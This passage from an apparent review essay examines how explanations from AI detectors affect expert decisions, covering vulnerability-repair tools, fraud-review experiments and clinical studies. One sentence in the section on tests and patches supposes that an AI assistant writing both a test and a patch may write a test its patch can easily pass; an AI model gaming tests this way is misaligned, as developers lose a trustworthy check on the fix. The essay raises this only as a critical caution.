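Wijekoon and Wiratunga (2023), in *A user-centred evaluation of DisCERN*, present a model-agnostic method that creates such versions:

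1. Search the training data for the most similar function that is not vulnerable.
2. Use LIME to rank the tokens in the flagged function.
3. Take the highest-ranked token, find the statements that contain it, and replace the best match with the corresponding statements from the similar function.
4. Run the detector again. If it still flags the code, repeat step 3 with the next token.

DisCERN shows the result as a "diff", a format most developers know from their daily work, which lists removed and added lines. For `make_code`, the similar function might reserve its memory with `malloc`, and DisCERN could copy that line. But it could also copy a line that returns an empty result. The detector might classify this version as safe, although the function would no longer create codes.

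DisCERN found a counterfactual for 85.5% of flagged C functions, 96.5% of Java functions and 97.6% of C# functions. These figures measure only whether the detector's output changed. Wijekoon and Wiratunga left checking the edited code against the language's grammar rules to future work, and in one of their published examples the edited code no longer treated an array as an array. DisCERN also changed much of the code, editing an average of 13 statements in C# functions that averaged 28.

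The test conditions were also favourable, because files in the test data often contain both a flawed function and its corrected version. In ordinary software, a close match with the right fix will probably be harder to find. The results from Cheng and colleagues are another reason for caution. A detector that has learned to recognise familiar fixes may accept code that only resembles one and keep flagging a sound repair that looks unfamiliar.

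#### DisCERN against LIME

Wijekoon and Wiratunga compared the two kinds of explanation in a study of self-described IT workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. One group of 78 saw DisCERN's diffs and another of 68 saw LIME's heatmaps. Each participant looked at three Java snippets of 11 to 33 lines, all with the same type of vulnerability. They listed the lines they would change, saw the explanation, and could then revise their list.

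| | DisCERN | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Lines named correctly before the explanation | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| "It helped me detect vulnerabilities" | 66.7% | 62.7% |
| "It helped me identify the lines to change" | 66.2% | 63.2% |

The differences in perceived helpfulness are small. With 234 responses in one group and 204 in the other, the standard error is at least 4.5 points by a rough calculation, so chance could easily explain both differences. The preference for counterfactuals was clearer for the longer snippets, while LIME did well on the shortest one.

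After seeing the explanations, the DisCERN group added more of the lines involved in the repair, and the researchers conclude that counterfactuals were more informative. However, a diff shows which lines to change, so participants may have copied them. Nobody had to write a repair, so the study measured only whether people could locate a fix. Only 21 of the 146 participants answered every question.

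Participants found both explanations helpful more often when they already thought the code was vulnerable. Of the responses in these cases, 84% in the DisCERN group and 78% in the LIME group said the explanation helped with detection, compared with 54% and 50% of the other responses. The paper calls participants "knowledgeable" if they answered "yes" when asked whether the code was vulnerable. But all three snippets were vulnerable, so "yes" was always correct, and some participants had probably guessed.

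### Explanations written by language models

Many development teams use static analysis tools, which check code against written rules without running it. The tools' warnings are often terse because one message has to cover every case in which a rule applies. *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Johnson, Fomina and colleagues, 2025) presents SAFE, a plugin that uses GPT-4o to explain these warnings. SAFE sends the model the warning, the surrounding code, the developer's level of experience and, where available, the path that untrusted data takes through the program. The model then describes the cause, the consequences and possible fixes.

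Four software security trainers rated explanations of three common types of vulnerability. They rated every explanation good or very good at avoiding invented information, and 90% good or very good on accuracy. Relevance scored worse, with 35% of ratings "poor", partly because the versions for different experience levels overlapped. The trainers thought the explanations would help beginners and intermediate developers, but no such developers took part and nobody repaired any code.

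In their own review, the researchers found a more serious problem, which was that GPT-4o's explanation still implied the code was vulnerable when the static analysis tool had raised a false alarm. This is unsurprising because SAFE's prompt contains a statement that a vulnerability has been detected and a request for an explanation. The explanation can therefore describe the code correctly, without inventing anything, and still support a false conclusion.

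Johnson and colleagues suggest telling the model to validate each warning first. GPT-4o might not have done this well. When the researchers asked it to find vulnerabilities in a set of Java test cases, it found essentially all of them, but 41% of its flags were wrong, compared with 22% for GPT-5, a later model. Better models should reduce the problem, but developers still need a way to tell whether a particular warning is wrong, even when its explanation is fluent.

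Another approach trains one model to both detect and explain flaws. Mao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainable Vulnerability Detection with Large Language Models*, had a large model write explanations of known flaws, then trained a smaller model on them. They gave the large model the type of each flaw in advance, so it only had to explain a correct answer, while the smaller model must also find the flaw. They score the smaller model's explanations for accuracy, clarity and "actionability", but the actionability score is based on the text, not on what developers do with it. Germano and Duarte (2025), in *A Study on Vulnerability Explanation Using Large Language Models*, report that all the models they tested, including GPT-4o, struggled to explain complex vulnerabilities adequately.

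#### SECGen: measuring the repair

Mamede and colleagues went further than the SAFE study by having people fix the code. Their tool, SECGen, takes a warning from CodeQL, a popular static analysis tool, and uses GPT-4o to turn it into a report with fixed sections:

- a header with the type, location and severity of the flaw;
- a summary of what is wrong, where, why it matters and how an attacker could exploit it;
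- the path of the data through the program;
- a suggested fix, with an explanation;
- the tools that produced the report.

Software then checks that each section contains the required information and flags, for example, a header with no severity level. This ensures that the report is complete but doesn't check whether its contents are true.

Twenty-five people, 14 of them with no security work experience, each repaired three C programs of about 100 lines. Each person used a SECGen report for one program, CodeQL's own output for another and a report from Amazon's AI assistant, AmazonQ, for the third. The researchers judged the repairs with unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves as intended), manual review and a formal verifier, which uses mathematical methods to look for remaining errors. A correct patch had to remove the vulnerability without changing what the program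 did.

SECGen's reports have more text and structure than CodeQL's, but they did not help people understand the vulnerabilities significantly better. Participants did repair the vulnerabilities faster with SECGen, taking 67% as long as with CodeQL. The researchers think the extra time with CodeQL is probably due to its lack of fix suggestions, so the result may reflect the benefit of suggesting a fix more than that of explaining the fault.

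The 67% is also rough. It comes from a statistical model that estimates 211 seconds with SECGen and 316 with CodeQL for the first program, counting only correct patches. For the second program, the same model's published coefficients add up to a negative time. The evidence on quality is similarly unclear. According to the paper's text, CodeQL's reports led to more patches that removed the fault but changed the program's behaviour, while the table of results shows the increase among incorrect patches.

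AmazonQ identified the fault in only one of the three programs, and none of its suggested fixes was correct. Nobody who used its reports produced a correct patch, even for the program where it had found the fault. Some CodeQL users did produce correct patches, although CodeQL suggested no fixes. This suggests that an incorrect suggestion can be worse than none, but the groups were too small to establish it.

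Participants also said which parts of a report helped them understand the vulnerability:

| Part of the report | Novices (14) | Intermediates (7) | Experts (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| Suggested patch | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| Explanation in plain language | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| CWE type | 21% | 29% | 50% |

The CWE type is the most specialised term in the report, and it was the least popular. One participant complained that technical names leave programmers to look up the real explanation. Al Debeyan and colleagues found that the type helped, but their participants may have valued it more because they were not comparing it with a sentence and a patch in the same report. The term, like the signs of melanoma, mainly helps readers who already recognise it, and most developers are not security specialists.

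### Tests and patches that can be run

Developers have to judge a written explanation by reading it, but they can run a test. SecureFlag's *Writing Fixes for Security Defects with AI Assistants* (2026), a company's practical guide, recommends that developers write a test that reproduces the vulnerability, confirm that it fails on the original code, then apply the fix and confirm that the test passes.

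Running a test before and after the repair lets the developer confirm the fault and check the fix. If a sound test fails on the original code, the fault is real and the warning is valid. If the test passes after the repair, the fault it reproduced is gone. A sound test cannot reproduce a fault that does not exist, so it cannot confirm a false alarm, even one that SAFE could explain persuasively.

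For `make_code`, a test could create a code, call another function, and then check that the code still consists of eight capital letters. The test could pass by luck if the expired memory is still intact. A memory checker, which stops a program when it uses expired memory, would make the test fail more reliably. Failing to reproduce a fault is therefore weaker evidence than reproducing one. The developer may also have run the wrong test, or the vulnerability may need conditions that are hard to set up.

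A failing test can also be misleading, because it might call a function with input that the rest of the program would never send it. The failure is then real, but no attacker could cause it. A written explanation of how untrusted data reaches the function is still useful here, because it helps the developer judge whether the test is realistic.

A patch needs more than one test. Adding `static` to line 2 would keep the array in memory permanently, so the test described above would pass. But every call would use the same nine bytes, so a second code would overwrite the first. A test that creates two codes and compares them with the originals would catch this. The `malloc` repair passes both tests, although the caller must now release the memory. Wijekoon and Wiratunga likewise suggest unit tests to check that DisCERN's repairs preserve what the code originally did.

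If an AI assistant writes both the test and the patch, it may write a test that its patch can easily pass. First running the test on the original code offers some protection, because a test that passes there has not reproduced the fault. SecureFlag also recommends asking the assistant to review its own fix, but the developer has to judge that written review like any other explanation.

A reproducing test does not show why the detector flagged the code. The detector may have reacted to a variable's name and been right by accident. The reason hardly matters to a developer repairing one fault, because the failing test is sufficient evidence that the fault exists, but it does matter to anyone deciding how far to trust the detector's future warnings.

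A test also covers only the fault it was written for. As printed, `make_code` uses `rand`, which produces the same sequence every time the program starts unless the programmer gives it a different starting value. Even with a different starting value, an attacker may be able to predict the results. If the codes serve as passwords, the function would still be insecure after its memory fault was completely fixed, even though it would pass every test described here.

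## Payment fraud: measuring decisions instead of opinions

Fraud review is high-stakes but not safety-critical, since a wrong decision loses money or a customer and rarely endangers anyone. It is still worth comparing with medicine and security because researchers have tested professional reviewers on their real task with real transactions. The researchers knew which transactions had turned out to be fraudulent, so they could score every decision.

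The two main experiments took place at the same large online retailer. Its model, a random forest, scores each order from 0 to 1,000 for fraud risk. Software approves orders that score below 500 (82% of the total) and declines those above 617 (3%). Human analysts review most of the rest, whose scores are the least conclusive.

### Accuracy when half the orders are fraudulent

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues gave three professional fraud analysts 1,300 past orders to accept or decline. For some orders, the analysts saw only the order data, such as addresses, items and payment history. For others, they also saw the model's score, either alone or with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (a method for models built from decision trees). Each explanation listed the six most influential features in readable English, with red for those that raised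 the score and green for those that lowered it.

| | Orders | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Genuine orders declined | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

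The score made analysts faster but less accurate, and both changes were statistically significant at the study's 10% threshold. The explanations seemed to restore much of the lost accuracy, but none of the gains over the score alone was significant.

The ranking also depends on the share of fraud in the sample. The researchers selected the orders so that half were fraudulent, while the true share among reviewed orders is about 15%. If the analysts had missed fraud and wrongly flagged legitimate orders at the same rates as in the study, but on a realistic mix, their accuracy would have been about 77% with the data only, 72% with the score, and 78% to 80% with explanations, so the data-only condition would no longer have been the most accurate.

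### Counting dollars instead of errors

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions. The retailer, model and analysts were the same, but the orders were new to the analysts and included the true 15% share of fraud. Analysts could also escalate a doubtful order to a senior colleague, as they can at work. Each of the seven conditions had 500 orders. Five conditions came from the earlier experiment, and the other two used placebo explanations.

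The researchers replaced accuracy with "percent dollar regret", the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions. With their cost estimates, it is

$$\text{regret} = \frac{0.8\,B + 3\,M}{4\,G}$$

Here *B* is the total value of the genuine orders that analysts blocked, *M* is the value of the frauds they missed, and *G* is the value of all genuine orders. The longer 2022 version of the paper explains where the numbers come from:

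- A genuine order is worth 4 times its value, once for the sale itself and 3 times for the customer's expected future purchases.
- Blocking a genuine order costs 0.8 times its value. There is a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer's future purchases, and 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8.
- Missing a fraud costs 3 times its value, because the retailer loses the goods, pays fees and may attract more fraud.

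Suppose two reviewers each handle 100 orders, of which 85 are genuine and worth $10,000 in total. Each reviewer makes ten mistakes.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | Blocks 10 genuine orders of $500 each | Misses 10 frauds of $20 each |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Cost | 10 × 0.8 × $500 = $4,000 | 10 × 3 × $20 = $600 |
| Regret | $4,000 / $40,000 = 10% | $600 / $40,000 = 1.5% |

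Accuracy does not distinguish the two reviewers, although A costs the retailer almost seven times as much as B. If every mistake had involved a $100 order, A would have lost $800 and B $3,000. A manager therefore needs to know both the type of each error and the value of the order.

Some of the cost estimates are rough. For example, the researchers assumed a 50% chance of losing a sale because the retailer's data did not show how many blocked customers paid another way. They therefore recalculated the results with a range of other values, none of which produced a statistically significant difference in regret between conditions.

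### Faster with a score, slower with an explanation

| | Regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Seconds per order | "I'm sure" of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 | 12% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 | 24% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 | 27% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 | 33% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 | 36% |

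Neither the score nor the explanations significantly reduced regret. The score did raise accuracy by almost six points, but mainly because analysts declined fewer genuine orders. They caught about the same share of frauds as before, and missing a fraud costs more than declining a genuine order of the same value.

The score also saved 28 seconds per order. The researchers counted each escalation as ten extra minutes, so by a rough calculation, about 22 of those seconds came from fewer escalations. SHAP then added 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter 14, and both increases were significant. A retailer that pays people to review orders would therefore pay for the extra time these two explanations take without getting a measurable benefit.

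Accuracy would have been a poor guide here. A reviewer who approved every order would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition, but would catch no fraud. If frauds and genuine orders had the same average value, that reviewer's regret would be about 13%. The LIME condition had the highest accuracy of the five and also the highest regret, although the difference in regret could be due to chance.

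The analysts felt more certain with explanations, significantly so with LIME and TreeInterpreter, but their decisions did not improve. Among intensive-care doctors and dermatologists, too, favourable ratings or greater confidence did not reliably come with better decisions.

Neither experiment found that explanations significantly improved on the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues call their findings drastically different from those of the earlier experiment, which they describe as having found a significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported that this gain was not significant. The results differ most clearly on the score, which lowered accuracy in the first experiment and raised it in the second.

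### How much the null result rules out

Explanations may have helped the analysts even though no significant benefit was found. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, recalculated the analysts' regret with 90% confidence intervals, which were 6.8% to 11.2% with the score alone and 7.8% to 11.6% with SHAP. With intervals this wide, a reduction in losses of a fifth could easily have gone unnoticed, and so could a similar increase.

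The orders also differed between conditions, so that no analyst would see the same order twice. Martin and colleagues calculated what the retailer would have lost if the model had decided alone. The model's regret was 16.4% on the orders in the LIME condition but 10.2% on those in the TreeInterpreter condition. LIME's poor result may therefore reflect harder or more expensive orders rather than worse explanations.

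The conditions also ran in a fixed order, and SHAP was the first explanation the analysts saw, so some of the extra time with SHAP may have come from getting used to a new display. The three analysts were the retailer's entire staff for this work, so the experiment represents that team well but cannot show how other analysts would respond.

Still, the result is consistent with other research. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles. In comparisons covering 7,706 participants, adding explanations to AI advice did little to improve performance, and studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. Feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples did not differ significantly in their effects.

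*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) gives one theoretical reason why gains are hard to find. Software computes an explanation from the case data and the model's output, so someone who already made perfect use of the data would learn nothing from the explanation. It can help only if people are overlooking something in the data or misjudging what it means.

Their reanalysis of two earlier experiments supports this. People were poor at spotting fake hotel reviews unaided, and LIME heatmaps raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. When people judged whether product reviews were positive, the explanations contained little information they had not already used, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points. Researchers can check for room for improvement before they build an explanation by testing people without one.

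### Fraud explanations in analysts' terms

Both fraud experiments tested only generic explanations. Their results give good reason to doubt that a list of influential features will improve fraud review, but no evidence that a domain-aware explanation would do better.

Some of the same researchers had already built a domain-aware alternative. In *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge* (Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020), a neural network first predicts concepts such as "Suspicious Email" and "High speed ordering", then uses them to predict fraud, the same concept-bottleneck design used for melanoma. To avoid labelling millions of orders by hand, the team matched concepts to rules in an older fraud system. For example, they matched a rule about a customer who had tried several cards in a week to "Suspicious Customer" and "Suspicious Payment".

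The network learned these automatic labels well but did much worse on the concepts that three fraud experts chose. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.54, and 0.61 after further training on the experts' labels. Even after that training, "Suspicious Customer" scored 0.36, worse than guessing. Analysts would often have seen a familiar phrase that an expert would not have applied to the order. The researchers did not test whether the concepts helped reviewers and left that to future work.

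More recent systems also use domain terms, but the evidence for their explanations is again mostly opinion. *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (Na, Park et al., 2026) links suspicious cryptocurrency transfers to known laundering patterns, such as splitting money across many accounts. Twenty-four experts rated these explanations significantly higher than feature-based ones for trust, usefulness and clarity.

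*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a live system at the Singaporean bank OCBC that looks for money mules, people whose accounts receive stolen money and pass it on. A language model turns the ten largest SHAP values into a short description of the warning signs. Analysts confirmed 89% of the new system's alerts as mules, compared with 61% under the old rules, while monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302.

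The bank introduced a new detection model at the same time as the text, so these impressive figures cannot show what the text contributed. The analysts who confirmed the alerts had also read the text. If it persuaded them to confirm some innocent customers as mules, the confirmation rate would rise even though their decisions had become worse. The evidence for the text itself is feedback from analysts, who found it less demanding than SHAP charts.

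*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) reports a more encouraging result from another field, helping conference organisers match research papers with suitable reviewers. The experiment used a stand-in task in which participants looked for the article that matched a summary. Participants were more confident but less accurate with highlights from generic methods than with the model's score alone. They did better with a method designed for the task, which highlighted the passages most similar to the summary, than with either. This method did not explain the model, so its success supports showing people relevant information, which domain-aware explanations may or may not do.

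### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test of domain terms would keep the model and its score the same and change only the explanation. Suppose the model flags an order that looks like card testing, in which thieves try stolen card numbers to find out which still work. Analysts could see one of three versions:

| Condition | Text shown with the order and its score |
|---|---|
| No explanation | None |
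| Generic | Main factors: six cards tried this week, orders 40 seconds apart, account opened today |
| Domain-aware | Likely card testing: six cards tried this week, orders 40 seconds apart, account opened today |

The two explanations present the same facts in the same format and at nearly the same length, so the comparison avoids the problem that clinicians may prefer a sentence to a chart regardless of content. If the domain-aware version also mentioned a fraud report about the same address, any improvement might come from that report, so the researchers would have to show it in every condition.

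The experiment needs a condition without an explanation. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a domain-aware explanation improved decisions or beat a generic one only because the generic one made them worse.

Every condition should also use the same orders. With three analysts, each order could appear once in each condition, reviewed by a different analyst each time. Rotating the conditions would prevent one analyst's skill, or growing practice, from favouring a particular explanation. The orders should contain false alarms at their usual rate, including some that the domain-aware version wrongly labels as card testing, because analysts will meet such errors at work.

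The outcome measure should be the cost of the decisions, including review time. Percent dollar regret is a good start, but it treats each order separately. An analyst who recognises card testing might also cancel other orders from the same device, which is remediation planning. A fair measure would count both the losses this prevents and any genuine orders it blocks.

A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that such a test would need about 10,000 orders per condition to detect a one-point change in regret, if the orders differed between conditions. At one minute per order, that is more than 160 hours of reviewing per condition. Using the same orders in every condition should reduce the number needed, because differences in their value and difficulty would largely cancel out.

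## Whether experts notice when an expert-sounding explanation is wrong

Experts may judge an explanation by whether they would have given the same reasons. If they would have, they may trust the detector more, even if it reached its answer in some other way, a risk that lists of raw features mostly avoid. This risk is the most serious objection to explanations in domain terms, because wording that suits experts better could also make them less likely to notice when it misdescribes the detector.

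Suppose a network flags a mole as melanoma in a photograph that also shows a ruler. An explanation of that decision may or may not be faithful to the network, and it may or may not match a dermatologist's reasons.

| | Matches a dermatologist's reasons | Does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Display names grey patterns; network relied on grey patterns | Display names the ruler; network relied on the ruler |
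| Not faithful | Display names grey patterns; network relied on the ruler | Display names a stray hair; network relied on grey patterns |

A dermatologist sees the same words in both cells of the table's left column. Checking the mole does not distinguish the two cases, because the grey patterns may really be there and the diagnosis may be correct. The harm comes later, when the network flags a harmless mole beside a ruler or misses a melanoma photographed without one.

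### Which property experts respond to

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) varied the two properties separately. They asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors to imagine advising an organisation on which image classifiers to adopt. For each classifier, participants saw a heatmap and an "F-score" (unrelated to F1) that measured the heatmap's faithfulness. The score is the share of slightly altered images on which the simple model behind the explanation gives nearly the same output as the classifier.

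The classifiers were imaginary, so the researchers could combine the properties freely. Each heatmap covered either the relevant part of the image or an irrelevant part, and had either a very high F-score, such as 0.95, or a very low one, such as 0.05. They told participants that every classifier was 97% accurate. Participants answered on a scale from −2 (reject) to +2 (recommend).

The researchers also created some of their experts by teaching the students, but not the doctors, to tell male from female monarch butterflies. They didn't teach anyone about the chest X-rays, which showed either pneumonia or a collapsed lung, because the doctors already knew the difference.

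| Change in average rating | Doctors, X-rays | Students, X-rays | Students, butterflies (taught) | Doctors, butterflies (untaught) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant region instead of irrelevant, high F-score | 1.81 | 0.23 | 1.50 | −0.10 |
| Relevant region instead of irrelevant, low F-score | 1.11 | 0.00 | 1.05 | 0.25 |
| High F-score instead of low, relevant region | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
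| High F-score instead of low, irrelevant region | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

Alignment affected the experts' trust much more than faithfulness did. The same was true of students who had only just learned about butterflies, so the effect seems to come from knowing the answer rather than from being a doctor.

Doctors can reasonably reject a classifier that demonstrably relies on the wrong part of an X-ray. Their mistake is clearest in the second row, where the heatmap has an F-score near zero. Such a heatmap gives almost no information about the classifier, so the area it highlights should not affect the doctors' ratings, but it changed them by 1.11 points.

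Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence for this is weaker. Only one of the four relevant differences was statistically significant (the 0.80 for untaught doctors), and hardly anything affected the students' ratings of the X-ray classifiers. The doctors also didn't ignore faithfulness completely. A high F-score raised their ratings by 0.82 points when the region was relevant, although this missed the strict significance threshold the researchers set because they ran 36 tests.

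The format may also have mattered, because the F-score was an unfamiliar number beside a familiar kind of picture. One doctor wrote that the heatmap was "more important than any F value stats". A plain warning that the heatmap did not describe the classifier might have had more effect.

### Where physicians look when the advice is dangerous

Some hope that experts given bad advice will find the flaw by examining the explanation. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, looked for this in a hospital's simulation suite. Nineteen intensive-care physicians each assessed six simulated patients with sepsis. They chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI recommendation and could change their doses. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and the other two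 were far too high or too low.

The researchers had invented the recommendations. Each appeared with four explanations:

- a sentence on how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives;
- the predicted effect on the patient's risk of death;
- the five most important inputs;
- the three most influential examples from the training data.

Eye-tracking glasses showed that the physicians' eyes paused on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, a significant difference. For the explanations, the averages were 94 and 75, which was not a clear difference. The researchers attribute the extra attention almost entirely to the recommendation itself. That may be too strong, because if 94 and 75 are averages for a single explanation, the four together account for about 30% of the increase. The researchers also acknowledge that they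 had too few physicians to detect a difference.

The physicians' final vasopressor doses were much further from the unsafe advice than from the safe advice (0.30 versus 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute). They seem to have recognised the unsafe advice from the dose and the patient, without much help from the explanations. Their fluid doses were about equally far from both kinds of advice.

The explanations could not have helped much, because each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a visibly poor explanation would have alerted the physicians. It also adds to the evidence against relying on ratings. The physicians rated the explanations' usefulness at 3.2 out of 4 on average, but their rating of each type did not correlate with how much they looked at it.

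### Explanations that helped some clinicians and hurt others

An average can hide large effects in opposite directions. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. Each judged 65 images three times: unaided, with a model's estimate, and with both the estimate and an explanation. The model compares parts of the new image with parts of its training images, and the explanation shows the best matches ("this looks like that").

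The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation. The second improvement was not significant. But individual results with explanations varied widely, with six clinicians improving by up to 7.1 days and four getting worse by up to 4.6.

One clinician's estimates agreed with the model's on 49% of images before the explanations and 98% with them. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error grew by 4.4 days. This clinician wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so ignoring it was usually a mistake.

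These explanations were fairly faithful, since the model works by comparing images and the display covered about 80% of its reasoning on average. But sonographers normally measure parts of the fetus, such as the head, and compare the result with a growth chart. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that this mismatch with how sonographers think lowered some participants' trust. If they are right, experts can also reject an accurate model because its real reasons look strange, which is the opposite of the error that domain-aware explanations encourage.

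Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. Clinicians who afterwards called the explanations helpful tended to have improved, whereas in the intensive-care studies ratings did not match behaviour. The study had only ten participants, so this is weak evidence that people can tell when an explanation has helped them.

Nicolson and colleagues also measured how often clinicians relied on the model appropriately. Because estimates are rarely exactly right or wrong, they counted reliance as appropriate if a clinician moved towards the model's estimate when it was better than the clinician's first one, or did not move towards it when it was worse. Reliance was appropriate in 65.8% of responses without explanations and 69.2% with them, again not a significant difference. Confidence rose slightly with explanations, but self-reported trust did not change significantly.

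### Empty and faulty explanations

A placebo explanation has the form of an explanation but no useful content. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, used placebos to test whether surveys can measure the quality of explanations. Online workers practised chess puzzles with an assistant that recommended moves after mistakes, then solved test puzzles without help. One group received only the recommended moves. A second also received placebos such as "This move is the most advantageous." A third received the reason for the move, for example that it "forks" the king and rook (one piece attacks both at once).

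| Average score (higher is better) | No explanation | Placebo | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Test, without help | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |

The score rewarded solving a puzzle quickly and in few moves. The group that had received real reasons did significantly better on the test than the placebo group, but the survey found no significant difference among the three groups in satisfaction or in how well they thought the assistant explained its moves. A survey alone would have missed the benefit of the real reasons.

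Three of the researchers' five predictions failed. Placebo explanations were not more satisfying than no explanation, participants did not rate real reasons as better explanations than placebos, and real reasons did not lead to significantly better test scores than no explanation. The analysis left out 44% of the test attempts because they were incomplete, too slow or full of mistakes. The participants were online workers with mixed chess skills, so the result shows that learners can fail to recognise an empty explanation, but it does not show that experts would.

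He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, gave eight clinicians faulty explanations without warning them. Their system recommends insulin doses and lists the ten most important reasons. For ten cases, the researchers shuffled the reasons and their contributions, and experts checked that the results made no medical sense. The faulty explanations reduced the system's benefit and sometimes reversed it, especially for the four junior clinicians. But the measure of benefit combined dose accuracy with the clinician's confidence, so part of the drop may reflect clinicians sensibly becoming less sure.

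#### How much experience protects

Other studies suggest that experience gives some protection against wrong advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on AI-assisted skin diagnosis with several kinds of explanation. Laypeople deferred to the AI more, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its mistakes.

But experience gives only limited protection. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. This experiment tested advice, not explanations. In Bergomi and colleagues' study of hospital admissions, the clinicians with more years of experience agreed with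 the model more often, though there were only ten of them.

Specialists may catch a wrong dose or an impossible anatomical claim. Their experience helps less when the stated reason is medically sound and the explanation is wrong only about what the model did, because medical training does not teach how a particular network works.

### T-FIX: scoring text for expert reasoning

*T-FIX*, the benchmark used at the start to score two explanations of sepsis risk, measures alignment on a larger scale. It covers seven tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine, with 100 examples per task. A language model drafted lists of criteria, and ten experts recruited by Havaldar and colleagues corrected the lists until they agreed that each one reflected their field's knowledge. One criterion for sepsis is that an age over 65 increases the risk.

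A second language model scores each explanation:

1. It splits the text into single claims.
2. It discards claims that the input does not support or that do not help to explain the prediction. On average, about 77% of claims survive.
3. It groups the remaining claims by the criteria they relate to. One claim can belong to several groups.
4. It judges whether each group matches its criterion completely (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0).

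Each claim takes the score of its best group, and the explanation's score is the average over all *n* claims:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{k:\,c_i\in G_k} a_k$$

Here *c* is a claim, *G* is the group of claims for criterion *k*, and *a* is that group's score. Discarded claims and claims in no group count as zero.

Take an invented explanation with four claims:

| Claim | Criterion | Score |
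|---|---|---|
| Temperature is 102°F | At least two signs of inflammation | 1 |
| Heart rate is 115 | At least two signs of inflammation | 1 |
| Patient is 64 | Age over 65 | 0.5 |
| Patient looks distressed | None | 0 |

The total is 2.5 and the average is 0.625. Grouping the temperature and heart rate matters because neither would meet the inflammation criterion alone. A drawback of averaging is that an explanation that made only the first two claims would score a perfect 1, even if it left out a dangerous blood test result.

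Havaldar and colleagues tested six language models that were available in January 2026. These are the results when the researchers simply asked for an answer and an explanation:

| Field | Task | Average of six models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | Emotion in online comments | 0.89 | 0.87–0.92 |
| Psychology | Politeness | 0.87 | 0.83–0.89 |
| Cosmology | Maps of matter in the universe | 0.82 | 0.74–0.90 |
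| Cosmology | Types of supernova and similar objects | 0.76 | 0.63–0.89 |
| Medicine | Safe areas to cut in gallbladder surgery | 0.68 | 0.54–0.76 |
| Medicine | Risk of cardiac arrest | 0.49 | 0.32–0.68 |
| Medicine | Risk of sepsis | 0.44 | 0.36–0.56 |

Scores were lowest on the two tasks most like the detection problems in hospitals. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, which worked less well on medical criteria that combine several symptoms. The sepsis experts also pointed out that doctors reason more flexibly than a fixed checklist allows. Prompting the models to reason in steps or question themselves did not generally raise the scores.

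A high score does not show that an explanation is faithful, because the scoring uses nothing from inside the model. If two models made the same prediction about a patient and gave the same explanation, they would get the same score, even if one had used the vital signs and the other the hospital's name. Havaldar and colleagues treat alignment and faithfulness as separate properties.

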